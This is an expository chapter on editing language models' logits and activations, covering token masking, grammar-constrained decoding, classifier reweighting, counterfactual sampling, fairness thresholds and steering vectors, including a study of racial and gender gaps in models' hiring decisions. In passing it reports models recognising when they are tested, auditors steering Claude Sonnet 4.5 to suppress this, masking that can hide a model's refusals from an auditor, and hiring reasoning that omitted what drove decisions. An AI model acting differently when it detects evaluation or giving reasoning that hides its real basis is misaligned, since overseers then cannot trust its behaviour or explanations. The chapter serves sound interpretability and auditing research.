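The simplest edit changes the logit of one token. Setting it to minus infinity masks the token, so its probability becomes zero and the other tokens share what it had in proportion to their own probabilities. Adding log X to the logit boosts the token instead. *CreditDecoding* (2025), which uses such boosts to speed up text generation, derives the new probability from the old one, p:

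p_new = Xp / ((1 − p) + Xp)

In the first section's example, "Paris" had a probability of 12%. Adding log 10, or about 2.3, to its logit raises this to 58%.

Banning a word by masking its tokens is difficult because the model may spell the word with different tokens or use a synonym. Masking a token also blocks harmless words that contain it.

Masking can also hide what the model would have done. Suppose an auditor asks a yes-or-no question, and the model assigns a probability of 6% to "yes", 4% to "no" and 90% to the first word of a refusal. Masking everything except "yes" and "no" raises their probabilities to 60% and 40%, so the results no longer show that the model would usually have refused.

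### Forcing a valid format

Programs that read a model's output often need it in a strict format, such as a database query. In grammar-constrained decoding, a checker masks every token that would make a valid completion impossible. According to *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025), most of the complexity comes from the mismatch between the model's tokens and the grammar's symbols. A command such as SELECT may span several tokens, so the checker must track incomplete symbols.

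Constrained sampling guarantees a valid format if the model finishes its output. The content may still be wrong. For example, a valid query can select the wrong column. Dobriban notes that constrained sampling can't currently ensure logical correctness.

Masking also distorts the probabilities of whole outputs. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that writes five digits, choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability each time. The grammar allows 00000 and any string that starts with 1, so 17 strings are valid. The unconstrained model is equally likely to write any of them, so each should have a probability of 1/17, or about 6%.

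With masking, 00000 has a probability of 1/2. Both digits are legal at the first step, so the mask has no effect there. If the model picks 0, the mask forces four more zeros. The other 16 strings share the remaining 1/2.

The remedy is to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the unconstrained model would go on to finish a valid string. That chance is 1/16 after a 0 and 1 after a 1, so the first digit's weights become

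0: 1/2 × 1/16 = 1/32

1: 1/2 × 1 = 16/32

Rescaled to add up to 1, these are 1/17 and 16/17, as they should be.

Calculating this chance exactly is impractical for real grammars, so Özgü and colleagues trained a small classifier to estimate it. For each grammar, they sampled 1,000 unconstrained outputs and recorded which were valid. The classifier learned to predict validity from the next token and the checker's position in the grammar. On 14 grammars from a program-synthesis benchmark, a simple version of the method came closer than masking to the correct distribution on 12, and its average divergence was about a quarter as large. It was also faster, taking 2.5 seconds per output compared with 3.0 for masking.

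A rival method that corrects the probabilities by repeated sampling took 16.6 seconds and was, on average, further from the target than masking. But the researchers had to cap it at 100 samples per grammar, so it might have done better with more. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model with the mask in place and rewards it for good complete outputs.

### Reweighting with another model

The same kind of correction can favour any quality that a classifier can predict. *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* (2025) describes a method called FUDGE, which can keep a chatbot's language simple enough for learners:

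P(next token | text so far, attribute) ∝ P(attribute | text so far and next token) × P(next token | text so far)

Here is an example with three candidate tokens, where the attribute is simple language:

| Token | Model's probability | Classifier's probability of simple language | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 20% |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 50% |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 30% |

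The classifier has to predict from only the start of a reply whether the finished reply will be simple, so an ordinary classifier trained to judge complete texts is unsuitable. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) uses the method to lower the probability of tokens that raise a headline's predicted clickbait score.

Another option is to combine the logits of several language models. *DExperts* (2021) adds an "expert" trained on desirable text and subtracts an "anti-expert" trained on undesirable text:

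o_new = o + α(o⁺ − o⁻)

Suppose the model gives an insult a logit of 2 and a neutral word 1, so the insult has a 73% chance if these are the only options. The expert gives them 0 and 2, and the anti-expert gives them 3 and 1. With α = 0.5, the new logits are

insult: 2 + 0.5 × (0 − 3) = 0.5

neutral word: 1 + 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 1.5

The insult's chance falls to 27%. With α = 1, it would fall to 5%.

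This arithmetic can also transfer the effects of training from one model to another. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) compared a 1-billion-parameter model's predictions before and after instruction training, then added the difference to the predictions of the untuned Llama-3.1-8B. The combination consistently did better than either Llama alone or the small trained model, without any change to Llama's weights.

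Subtracting logits can promote nonsense, however. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) describes contrastive decoding as scoring each token by (1 + β) times a strong model's logit minus β times a weak model's. With β = 1, a sensible token with a logit of 3 in the strong model and 2 in the weak model scores 2 × 3 − 2 = 4. An absurd token with logits of −5 and −15 scores higher, at 2 × (−5) + 15 = 5, only because the weak model gives it an even lower logit than the strong model does. To prevent this, the method first masks tokens whose probability in the strong model is below a chosen fraction of the top token's.

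All these methods run at least one extra model at every step, and many need a new one for each attribute. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) reduces the computation needed by building a simpler statistical copy of the language model once and using it to estimate how a reply is likely to continue. With any of these methods, the text can improve only in ways that the extra model detects, so a classifier that misses sarcastic insults will let them through.

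### What the same reply would have been

To find out how an edit would have changed a particular reply, an experimenter can reuse the original random numbers, or noise, with the Gumbel-max method from the section on observing and changing models. In this example with three tokens, the highest total of log-probability and noise wins:

| Token | Original probability | Log | Noise | Total | Edited probability | Log | Total with the same noise |
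|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.1 | −0.59 | 0.7 | −0.36 | −0.26 |
| 2 | 0.3 | −1.20 | 0.9 | −0.30 | 0.2 | −1.61 | −0.71 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −1.61 | 0.2 | −1.41 | 0.1 | −2.30 | −2.10 |

The model originally picked token 2, and the edited model picks token 1 with the same noise. With fresh noise, the edited model would pick token 1 only 70% of the time. A change of token would then be weak evidence that the edit mattered, because even the unedited model would pick something other than token 2 in 70% of new draws.

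In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) save the state of the random number generator at each token so that they can reuse the noise. If the noise was not saved, Ravfogel and colleagues draw a total (logit plus noise) for the chosen token, then draw lower totals for the other tokens, and subtract the logits to get possible noise values.

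The answer then becomes a probability, and it depends on the assumed sampling scheme. A common alternative to Gumbel noise lists the tokens in some order, gives each a stretch of the line from 0 to 1 as long as its probability, and picks a random point. If all we know is that the original model chose token 2, the schemes give these chances for the edited model's choice:

| Scheme | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
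|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel noise | 35% | 65% | 0% |
| Random point, order 1, 2, 3 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Random point, order 1, 3, 2 | 0% | 67% | 33% |
| Fresh noise | 70% | 20% | 10% |

Every scheme gives the edited model the same overall probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, so ordinary sampling cannot show which scheme is right. The third row looks odd because the choice can switch from token 2 to token 3, even though the edit halved token 3's probability and lowered token 2's by only a third. Gumbel noise rules this out because it allows a switch only to a token whose probability has risen relative to that of the original choice. This property is called counterfactual stability.

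Ravfogel and colleagues add that, with more than two tokens, only Gumbel noise reproduces softmax if each token's total is its logit plus independent noise from one shared distribution. But there are also stable schemes outside that family, and Chatzi and colleagues cite an argument that stability must be justified for each application. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that the method always makes the observed token more likely than it would be with fresh noise, as with the 65% and 20% here. This may preserve wording that no longer suits the edited context. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) puts this effect to use, adjusting its strength to control how closely rewritten student writing follows the original.

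### Side effects that reused noise reveals

An unedited model given the same noise would write exactly the same text again, so any difference in the edited model's text comes from the edit. Ravfogel and colleagues used this to test methods meant to change only one thing. They had models continue 500 openings from Wikipedia sentences that had little to do with the edits, then regenerated the continuations with the edited models.

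The most precise method was MEMIT, which changes a few weight matrices to alter a stored fact. After it changed the Louvre's location from Paris to Rome in GPT2-XL, unrelated continuations still differed from the originals by a normalised edit distance of 10–15%. The edit may have directly affected a smaller share of the tokens, because one early difference can change the rest of a sentence.

The edit was also unreliable for sentences about the Louvre itself. Of the new versions of 75 sentences that originally placed the museum in Paris, only 54.6% placed it in Rome. Other details changed too. In one sentence, the museum's founding moved from 1308 to 1108 and its founder became a pope. This could be a side effect of the method or a reasonable consequence of the new location, since the model may associate popes with Rome.

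Chatzi and colleagues took a sad story that Llama 3 8B had written about a Captain Lyra and changed her name to Maeve. When the model regenerated the text after the name with new sampling noise, the story diverged from the original after a few words. Reusing the original noise kept the story the same for longer, but it ended happily, so even an apparently irrelevant name affected the plot.

They also had the model invent census records for 114 people, then changed each person's sex and regenerated everything after it in the record. The original men and women had the same median income. But when their sex was changed, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose. As in the earlier hypothetical hiring records, the group figures were equal, and the effect appeared only when the experimenters changed the trait.

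### Choosing a threshold

Many systems make decisions by comparing a score with a threshold. Dobriban describes how to choose the threshold so that a model refuses at most 10% of requests. The developer runs the model on 99 typical prompts, gives each answer a risk score, and uses the 90th lowest score as the threshold. The model then refuses whenever an answer's score is above the threshold. If the next prompt comes from the same population, its answer's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the model refuses at most 10% of the time. This limits how often the model refuses, but doesn't guarantee that its answers are correct.

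Thresholds can also differ between groups of people. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, use this to achieve what they call equalized odds:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

Here Ŷ is the decision, A the group and Y the actual outcome. Both groups must have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. This requires only records of scores, groups and outcomes, whereas counterfactual fairness requires a model of how society affects people.

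*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which a score labels people as high-risk. The predicted outcome happens to 50% of group A and 30% of group B:

| | Group A, threshold 0.50 | Group B, threshold 0.50 | Group B, threshold 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 26.7% | 9.3% | 26.9% |
| False negative rate | 28.2% | 52.6% | 26.6% |
| Share of "high-risk" labels that are correct | 73.1% | 68.5% | 53.9% |

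Lowering group B's threshold to 0.30 nearly equalises both error rates, but overall accuracy falls from 75.1% to 72.9%. Among 1,000 members of group B, the change correctly labels about 78 more people and wrongly labels about 123 more. Whether this helps group B depends on what the label leads to, such as extra support or detention.

Hardt and colleagues used about 300,000 American credit scores from 2003 to measure how much different fairness rules would cost a lender. One threshold for everyone earned 99.3% of the maximum profit. Equalising approval rates among people who would repay earned 92.8%, equalized odds (matching both error rates across groups) earned 80.2%, and equal approval rates for whole groups earned 69.8%. Equalized odds cost so much because the scores predicted default better for White borrowers than for other groups, so the lender had to make decisions about everyone as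 inaccurate as those for the group with the least reliable scores. Equalized odds also required two thresholds per group, with a random decision for anyone between them.

The measured drop in accuracy also depends on the accuracy measure. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), adjusting thresholds lowered accuracy for the worst-off group by 13.3 points, but by only 3.2 points when both outcomes counted equally. Adjustments can also help a group that already has the advantage. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) found this with two of the six adjustments it tested on an early-warning system, because they used group size to determine which group was disadvantaged.

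### The objection to separate thresholds

In the example above, a person with a score of 0.4 is high-risk in group B but not in group A. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) objects that equal false positive rates require this kind of difference when the outcome is more common in one group, so the rule treats people differently even when they have the same risk score.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) adds that unequal error rates are poor evidence of discrimination. If more members of one group have scores just above the threshold, the error rates will differ even when everyone faces the same standard. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) shows that, for certain definitions of fairness, the best trade-off with performance can involve selecting people with lower predicted probabilities over others in the same group with higher ones.

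Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that their method can amount to a kind of affirmative action. They argue that an inaccurate score otherwise harms the people it predicts badly, whereas their rule shifts the burden to the decision-maker, who can pay for better data. That argument is strongest for a lender, which loses profit, and weaker in the high-risk example, where the extra false positives harm members of group B.

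### Why fixing the output doesn't reveal the cause

Hardt and colleagues also prove that equalising error rates can't show why they differed. They compare two scenarios. In the first, a score uses a stand-in for race, such as the languages spoken at home. In the second, the score uses only income, which differs between racial groups and directly affects whether people repay a loan. Race, scores and repayment can have the same joint distribution in both scenarios, so the same adjustment equalises the error rates in both. But removing the stand-in would be enough only in the first scenario, because the second score doesn't use one.

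Edits to a language model's logits have the same limitation. Lowering the logit of "Rome" makes "Paris" more likely whether the model confused two landmarks, misread the question or copied a mistake from the prompt. The edit comes after the computation that produced the logit, so it can't show which of these caused the error. To find out, the experimenter has to change something earlier, such as the prompt or an activation.

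## Editing activations to change behaviour

Editing an activation, unlike editing a logit, changes the computation that leads to the answer. For example, a developer can edit activations to make replies more formal or to stop an applicant's name from affecting a decision.

### Building a steering vector

Suppose a developer wants a model to write more formally. In the notation of Dobriban, the usual procedure has five steps:

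1. Collect pairs of texts that differ in formality and as little else as possible.
2. Run the model on both texts in each pair and record the activation e at a chosen layer.
3. Subtract the casual text's activation from the formal one's, and average these differences over all the pairs. The result is the steering vector c.
4. In a new run, replace e(x) with e(x) + λc at that layer and let the later layers continue.
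5. Repeat with several values of λ, measuring both the formality of the replies and any side effects.

Averaging cancels out differences that vary randomly from pair to pair, such as topic, but not differences that all the pairs share. If the formal texts are always longer, adding c will probably make replies longer too.

Choosing a layer and strength takes some searching. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) first found the layers where steering reliably changed the intended behaviour, then chose one near the middle of that range (layer 16 of 34 in Gemma-3-4B). They measured strength relative to the typical size of activations at that layer, because a vector that is large in one layer may be negligible in another. They found the widest range of strengths that left the text intact, then sampled four replies to each of 96 prompts at five strengths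 within it.

The developer should choose the steering strength λ on one set of prompts and report results on another. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) instead tested a range of strengths, from the first that visibly changed the text to one that made it incoherent, and counted the best score for each question. This shows whether some strength works, but it overstates the results a user would get, because the user must choose a strength before seeing the replies.

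### Adding, removing and affine editing

Researchers can also use a vector to erase a distinction. Karvonen and Marks (2025) describe three kinds of edit in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*: adding a vector, removing a direction, and affine editing, which moves an activation to a chosen position along that direction.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. It averages (7, 6) on formal requests and (4, 2) on casual ones, so c = (3, 4). Dividing c by its length, 5, gives the unit direction u = (0.6, 0.8). The position of an activation v along this direction is

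⟨v, u⟩ = 0.6 × first number + 0.8 × second number

This is 9 for the average formal request and 4 for the average casual one. Removing the direction sets the position to zero:

v′ = v − ⟨v, u⟩u

Affine editing sets it to a neutral value b:

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

Here b is the midpoint between the two averages, (9 + 4) / 2 = 6.5. The table applies each edit to one formal and one casual request:

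| Edit | Formal request | Position | Casual request | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (8, 4) | 8 | (1, 3) | 3 |
| Add c | (11, 8) | 13 | (4, 7) | 8 |
| Remove the direction | (3.2, −2.4) | 0 | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0 |
| Affine edit with b = 6.5 | (7.1, 2.8) | 6.5 | (3.1, 5.8) | 6.5 |

Adding c moves both activations towards the formal side but leaves them 5 apart. This edit suits a developer who wants more formal replies, but it wouldn't stop the model from answering formal and casual requests differently. The other two edits erase the difference along u. Neither changes the part of the activation at right angles to u, so any information about formality stored there remains.

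Removal puts the activations at a position of zero, well below the averages of both groups, so it may create an off-distribution state, as described in the section on checking internal results. Affine editing puts them at the midpoint between the two groups.

Adding a vector can also overshoot, as with the formal request, which ends up at 13. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports another case, in which one method largely preserved Llama-3.3-70B's general ability when steering it towards compassion, but lowered its MMLU exam score by 16 points when steering it towards honesty. Neutral text fell on the dishonest side of the method's boundary, so the method steered text that needed no correction.

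### Learned features and prompting

Sparse autoencoders offer another source of directions, one for each feature they learn. Training an autoencoder requires no labelled pairs, but someone then has to work out what each feature does. To steer with a feature, an experimenter fixes it at a chosen value α. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, add back whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild, so their edit simplifies to

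v′ = v + (α − z)d

where z is the feature's current value and d is its direction. Raising a feature from 2 to 10 therefore adds 8d. Like affine editing, this adjusts the size of the edit to the activation.

*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering, found that simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders and that prompting worked much better than either. A language model gives each reply three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is their harmonic mean, 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c), so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. A reply that gets zero on any of the three, such as a fluent reply that ignores the instruction, scores zero overall.

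Jørgensen and Hansen argue that *AxBench* underrated sparse autoencoders. They matched features in Gemma 2 9B to tags, such as "baseball", that users had given to Stack Exchange posts, and kept the best matches. They also tuned the strength separately for each feature, whereas *AxBench* used one strength for all of them. The features then did about as well as LoRA had in the benchmark, but still not as well as prompting. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains small additional matrices. Its score comes from the benchmark's original concepts, so the comparison is inexact. The new concepts may have been easier, since prompting scored higher on them too.

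A larger comparison also favours prompting. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models and measured side effects on language quality, knowledge, mathematics, bias and safety as well as the intended change. The table shows four methods on the smaller model, with changes measured on scales from 0 to 2:

| Method | Gain in expressing the concept | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages | Loss of fluency, English |
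|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| A-PSR (learned direction with adaptive strength) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 |

A-PSR expressed the concept most strongly, but it reduced relevance more than prompting did. On both models, every activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also had larger side effects overall. The simple difference of averages had little effect on the concept and greatly reduced fluency. Thirteen methods raised the smaller model's overall score by at least 0.1, but neither of the two sparse-autoencoder methods did. This seems to conflict with Jørgensen and Hansen's result, but they tuned the strength for each feature, while Yang and colleagues chose one strength per method for this comparison.

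How researchers select features may also matter. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) recommends choosing features by their effect on the output rather than by the inputs that activate them. Jørgensen and Hansen found that a filter based on output effects helped only modestly.

These benchmarks mostly test whether a model can work a concept into its reply, which is easy to request in a prompt. The case for steering is stronger when the model doesn't reliably follow the prompt's instructions.

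### Hiring decisions that instructions did not fix

Karvonen and Marks gave models real résumés from the information technology sector, changed the names to suggest a different race or gender, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short legal reminder to a detailed description of fair hiring. With simple prompts, the gaps between groups were close to zero, as earlier studies had found.

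They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral Small 24B's racial gap rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across the study, gaps reached 12 points when averaged over the four instructions and 15 points for particular combinations of model, instruction and context. The gaps always favoured Black and female candidates.

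Meta's description includes phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which might have combined with the anti-bias instructions to cause the gap. When Karvonen and Marks removed those phrases, gaps of similar size remained.

Asking the commercial models to reason in writing before deciding eliminated the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. In those cases, keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in the models' reasoning.

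Karvonen and Marks also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the demographic signal changed. Its reasoning did not mention race or gender in any of these cases either. Some of the decisions may have changed at random, in which case there was nothing to mention. But random changes would not usually favour one group by the 10 or 11 points found in that test.

To reduce the gaps, they applied affine editing to four open-weight models. They computed directions for race and gender from short decision scenarios written by a language model, so the résumés played no part in choosing the directions. At each layer, they subtracted one group's average activation from the other's and divided each number by its standard deviation, which stops a few highly variable numbers from dominating the direction. They then scaled the result to length 1 and set b to the midpoint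 between the groups. The edit subtracts both corrections at every layer and token:

v′ = v − (⟨v, u_race⟩ − b_race)u_race − (⟨v, u_gender⟩ − b_gender)u_gender

If the two directions overlap, correcting the position along one also shifts it along the other, so neither ends up exactly at its midpoint. The edit still reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every case, and usually to under 1 point. In settings where the models had shown no bias, it changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points.

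Scores on MMLU, a test of general ability, fell by 0.1 percentage points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B and 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B. Gemma 3 12B's score fell the most, from 73.2% to 69.5%.

In preliminary tests, removing the directions altogether worked for Gemma 2 and Mistral but left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks suspect that Gemma 3 is more sensitive because its activations are unusually large. Their size could matter because, as in the worked example, removal moves activations more when their ordinary positions are further from zero.

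Karvonen and Marks also tested the edit on résumés without names, which instead listed membership of an alumni group at either a historically Black college, such as Howard University, or a mostly White one, such as Georgetown. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges, and the edit reduced this gap, even though the directions came from scenarios that didn't mention colleges. This suggests that the race direction captures more than particular names. A direction computed from unrelated scenarios would be less likely to reduce a gap caused only by differences in the colleges' prestige or specialisms.

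The résumé prompts had no detailed job descriptions, and the study covered only two racial groups and two genders. The commercial models developed similar gaps, but their customers can't apply this edit themselves because they have no access to the activations.

### Locating a failure and repairing it

In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) organise more than 200 papers around two stages, finding the component responsible for a behaviour and then editing it. The hiring study skipped the first stage and edited every layer. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) tried both stages on the same failures.

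They took 677 grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K and either replaced the characters' names or rewrote the numbers, for example changing "$5" to "5 dollars". They counted a flip when a model solved the original but not the reworded version. They then tried to recover the right answer by patching, and separately to repair the failures with a steering vector:

| Model | Flips, share of all problems | Recovered by patching | Repaired by steering |
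|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 43 of 60 | 27 of 222 (12.2%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 0 of 60 | 14 of 195 (7.2%) |
| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 3 of 60 | 16 of 305 (5.2%) |

For patching, the researchers ran the model on the reworded problem and, one layer at a time, replaced the activations at the changed tokens with activations from the original problem. For steering, they averaged the differences in activations between original and reworded problems and added this average to the activations in new runs. Fine-tuning the layers they had identified repaired 11.3% of failures in Llama, 7.2% in Qwen and 4.9% in Mistral, which was no better than steering. Editing an MLP layer's weights in Qwen made the results slightly worse.

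Han and colleagues conclude that failures are easier to repair when patching can localise them, because Llama did best at both localisation and repair. The evidence is thin because it comes from three models, and the difference in steering repairs between Llama and Qwen could be chance (p is about 0.09). Even in Llama, patching recovered 72% of the failures it was tried on, while steering repaired only 12%.

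Patching copies activations from a version of the same problem that the model solved, so it can correct each problem differently, while the steering vector makes the same change to every problem. Suppose three failures need corrections of +4, −2 and +1 along some direction. Patching could supply each one. A steering vector that applied their average, +1, would fix the third, fall short on the first and push the second the wrong way. But patching wouldn't work as a repair in actual use, because a developer wouldn't have a solved version of each problem to copy from, and wouldn't need a repair if they did.

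The study also lacks placebo edits, such as a patch from an unrelated problem or a random vector of the same size, so some of the recoveries could be accidental. When Han and colleagues deleted one MLP layer's output at a time from Qwen, at least one deletion restored the right answer in 29 of 60 failures, although patching had recovered none. If each deletion had a 2% chance of doing so by accident, at least one of the 28 deletions would succeed 43% of the time (1 − 0.98²⁸). The study also doesn't report whether the steering vectors used for repair introduced errors on problems that the models had solved.

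The patching results for Qwen and Mistral are also puzzling. When two prompts have the same number of tokens, restoring every changed token at an early layer nearly restores the original prompt, so it should recover at least some answers. But changing "$5" to "5 dollars" can alter the number of tokens, and the resulting misalignment between runs might explain some of the failures to recover answers.

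The flip rates may not apply to current systems, because all three models are small and date from 2024 or earlier. Rewriting the numbers caused Mistral to flip on 63.1% of problems, a surprisingly high rate for such a small change. Some of these flips may have occurred because the model wrote its answer in a form the checker didn't expect.

Locating a stored fact, like locating a reasoning failure, does not necessarily show how to change it. In 2023 Hase and colleagues found that the layers where patching seemed to locate a fact were a poor guide to which layers to edit. Patching measures which activations carry information in a particular run, whereas a weight edit has to produce the new fact in many later runs. Editing other layers may achieve this even if those layers contributed little to the original answer.

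An edit that works on test inputs can also fail on new ones. Joshi and colleagues cite a case where deleting a circuit suppressed a behaviour on the test set, but the circuit proved brittle when the inputs changed. Dobriban says there are not yet fully rigorous methods for intervening on the mediators that researchers identify. Until there are, the practical course is to test each edit both on the failures it is meant to repair and on cases the model already handles correctly.

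### Side effects and unreliable vectors

Some behaviours are hard to steer. Ong and colleagues built vectors for 67 everyday behaviours, such as being concise or admitting uncertainty, in three open-weight models. Only 47 to 52 of the vectors reliably changed the intended behaviour. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which the effects of steering varied considerably between prompts, concepts and models.

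The vectors that worked usually changed other behaviours too. Ong and colleagues had a language model score every reply for all 67 behaviours. Depending on the model, each vector changed an average of about 22 to 33 of the other 66 behaviours (33% to 50%). The median side effect, over the full range of strengths tested, was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4. Random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, so a general disturbance to the model's activations doesn't explain the side effects.

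Steering that made replies show more initiative also tended to make explanations longer and more detailed, and concise replies rarer. This trade-off accounted for about 64% of the variation in the side effects. A developer who steers towards thoroughness should therefore check whether replies have become too long, even if they score well on everything else.

Comparing steering vectors is a poor way to predict the side effects of steering. Researchers often use cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones, but it explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects. One reason is that a pair of vectors has only one cosine similarity, while steering towards each behaviour can affect the other differently. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards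 admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs in 18–26% of cases.

Ong and colleagues made better forecasts by estimating how a vector's effect spreads through later layers and using probes to read the result. They learned both the estimate and the probes from ordinary text, without steering the model. For large side effects, they correctly predicted whether a behaviour would strengthen or weaken in 68–78% of cases. Such forecasts could help a developer decide what to measure, but they are too inaccurate to replace the measurements.

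A change in the intended behaviour also needs a placebo, since any large edit may alter a model's style. *How Far Can You Steer?* uses three:

- A vector of the same length tests whether the size of the edit explains the result.
- A vector built from the same texts with shuffled labels tests whether the result depends on the intended contrast.
- A vector that changes the output on unrelated prompts by the same amount tests whether the intended change is larger than one would expect from general disruption.

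### Different vectors with similar effects

A vector that beats these placebos may still not be the only one that works. Suppose an output score is the sum of two activations. Adding (2, 0), (0, 2) or (5, −3) to them raises the score by 2, so we can't tell from the score alone which vector, if any, matches how the model stores the concept.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) extends this argument to language models. Adding a small edit λc to an activation changes the logits by roughly λJc, where the matrix J contains the gradients of the logits with respect to the activation. If Jn = 0 for some direction n, then adding any multiple of n to c does not change the effect. However, the gradients differ between prompts, so a direction that has no effect on one prompt may have one on another. The approximation also becomes less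 reliable as the edit grows.

They tested five traits, including formality and politeness, in a Llama and a Qwen model. For each trait, they built one vector from the average difference in activations between paired prompts and another from the direction in which the activations varied most. The cosine similarity between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet replies steered with either received trait scores that differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations.

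Vectors with similar trait scores can still produce different outputs. In a separate test, Venkatesh and Kurapath added a random direction at right angles to the original vector. In Qwen, this moved the logits about as far as the original steering did, even though the trait scores stayed close. Two vectors that both had little effect on a trait would also receive similar scores, so the comparison is informative only when both clearly change the behaviour.

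A developer who only wants more formal replies can use whichever vector has the fewest side effects. But a researcher who claims that a vector is the model's representation of formality needs evidence beyond successful steering, such as results from the tests of proposed mechanisms described earlier.

### Uses in auditing and training

Steering can help auditors create conditions that are hard to produce with a prompt, as Anthropic did when it made Claude Sonnet 4.5 less able to recognise tests. Auditors can also use steering to test their tools. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) studies a tool that describes a model's activations in words. These descriptions are hard to check without knowing what the activations contain, so the experimenters added vectors for known concepts to a Qwen model's activations while it read 48 documents, and measured how often the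 tool's descriptions mentioned those concepts.

They began with 58 concepts but dropped xylophones because adding that vector did not make Qwen talk about xylophones. If they had kept it, the tool might have been marked wrong for leaving xylophones out of its description, even though the problem was with the vector. In the main test, each added vector was as long as a typical activation at that layer. A concept that arises naturally may be represented much more weakly, so a tool that detects the added concepts could still miss naturally occurring ones.

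Developers can also train a model in a way that prepares it for later editing. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, a model from the company Guide Labs, in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They compiled a library of over 33,000 concepts and used it to label the model's training text. The module they added between the last transformer layer and the final matrix represents each concept as a direction. Developers can strengthen or weaken a concept by scaling its contribution.

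Each logit is exactly the sum of the module's contributions, so a developer can calculate how an edit will change the logits at that step. No later layers can compensate for the edit, as they can after an edit in the middle of an ordinary model. The module makes up 4% of the model's parameters, and Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average for similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. But part of each prediction bypasses the labelled concepts, so weakening a concept does not guarantee that the model stops using that information.
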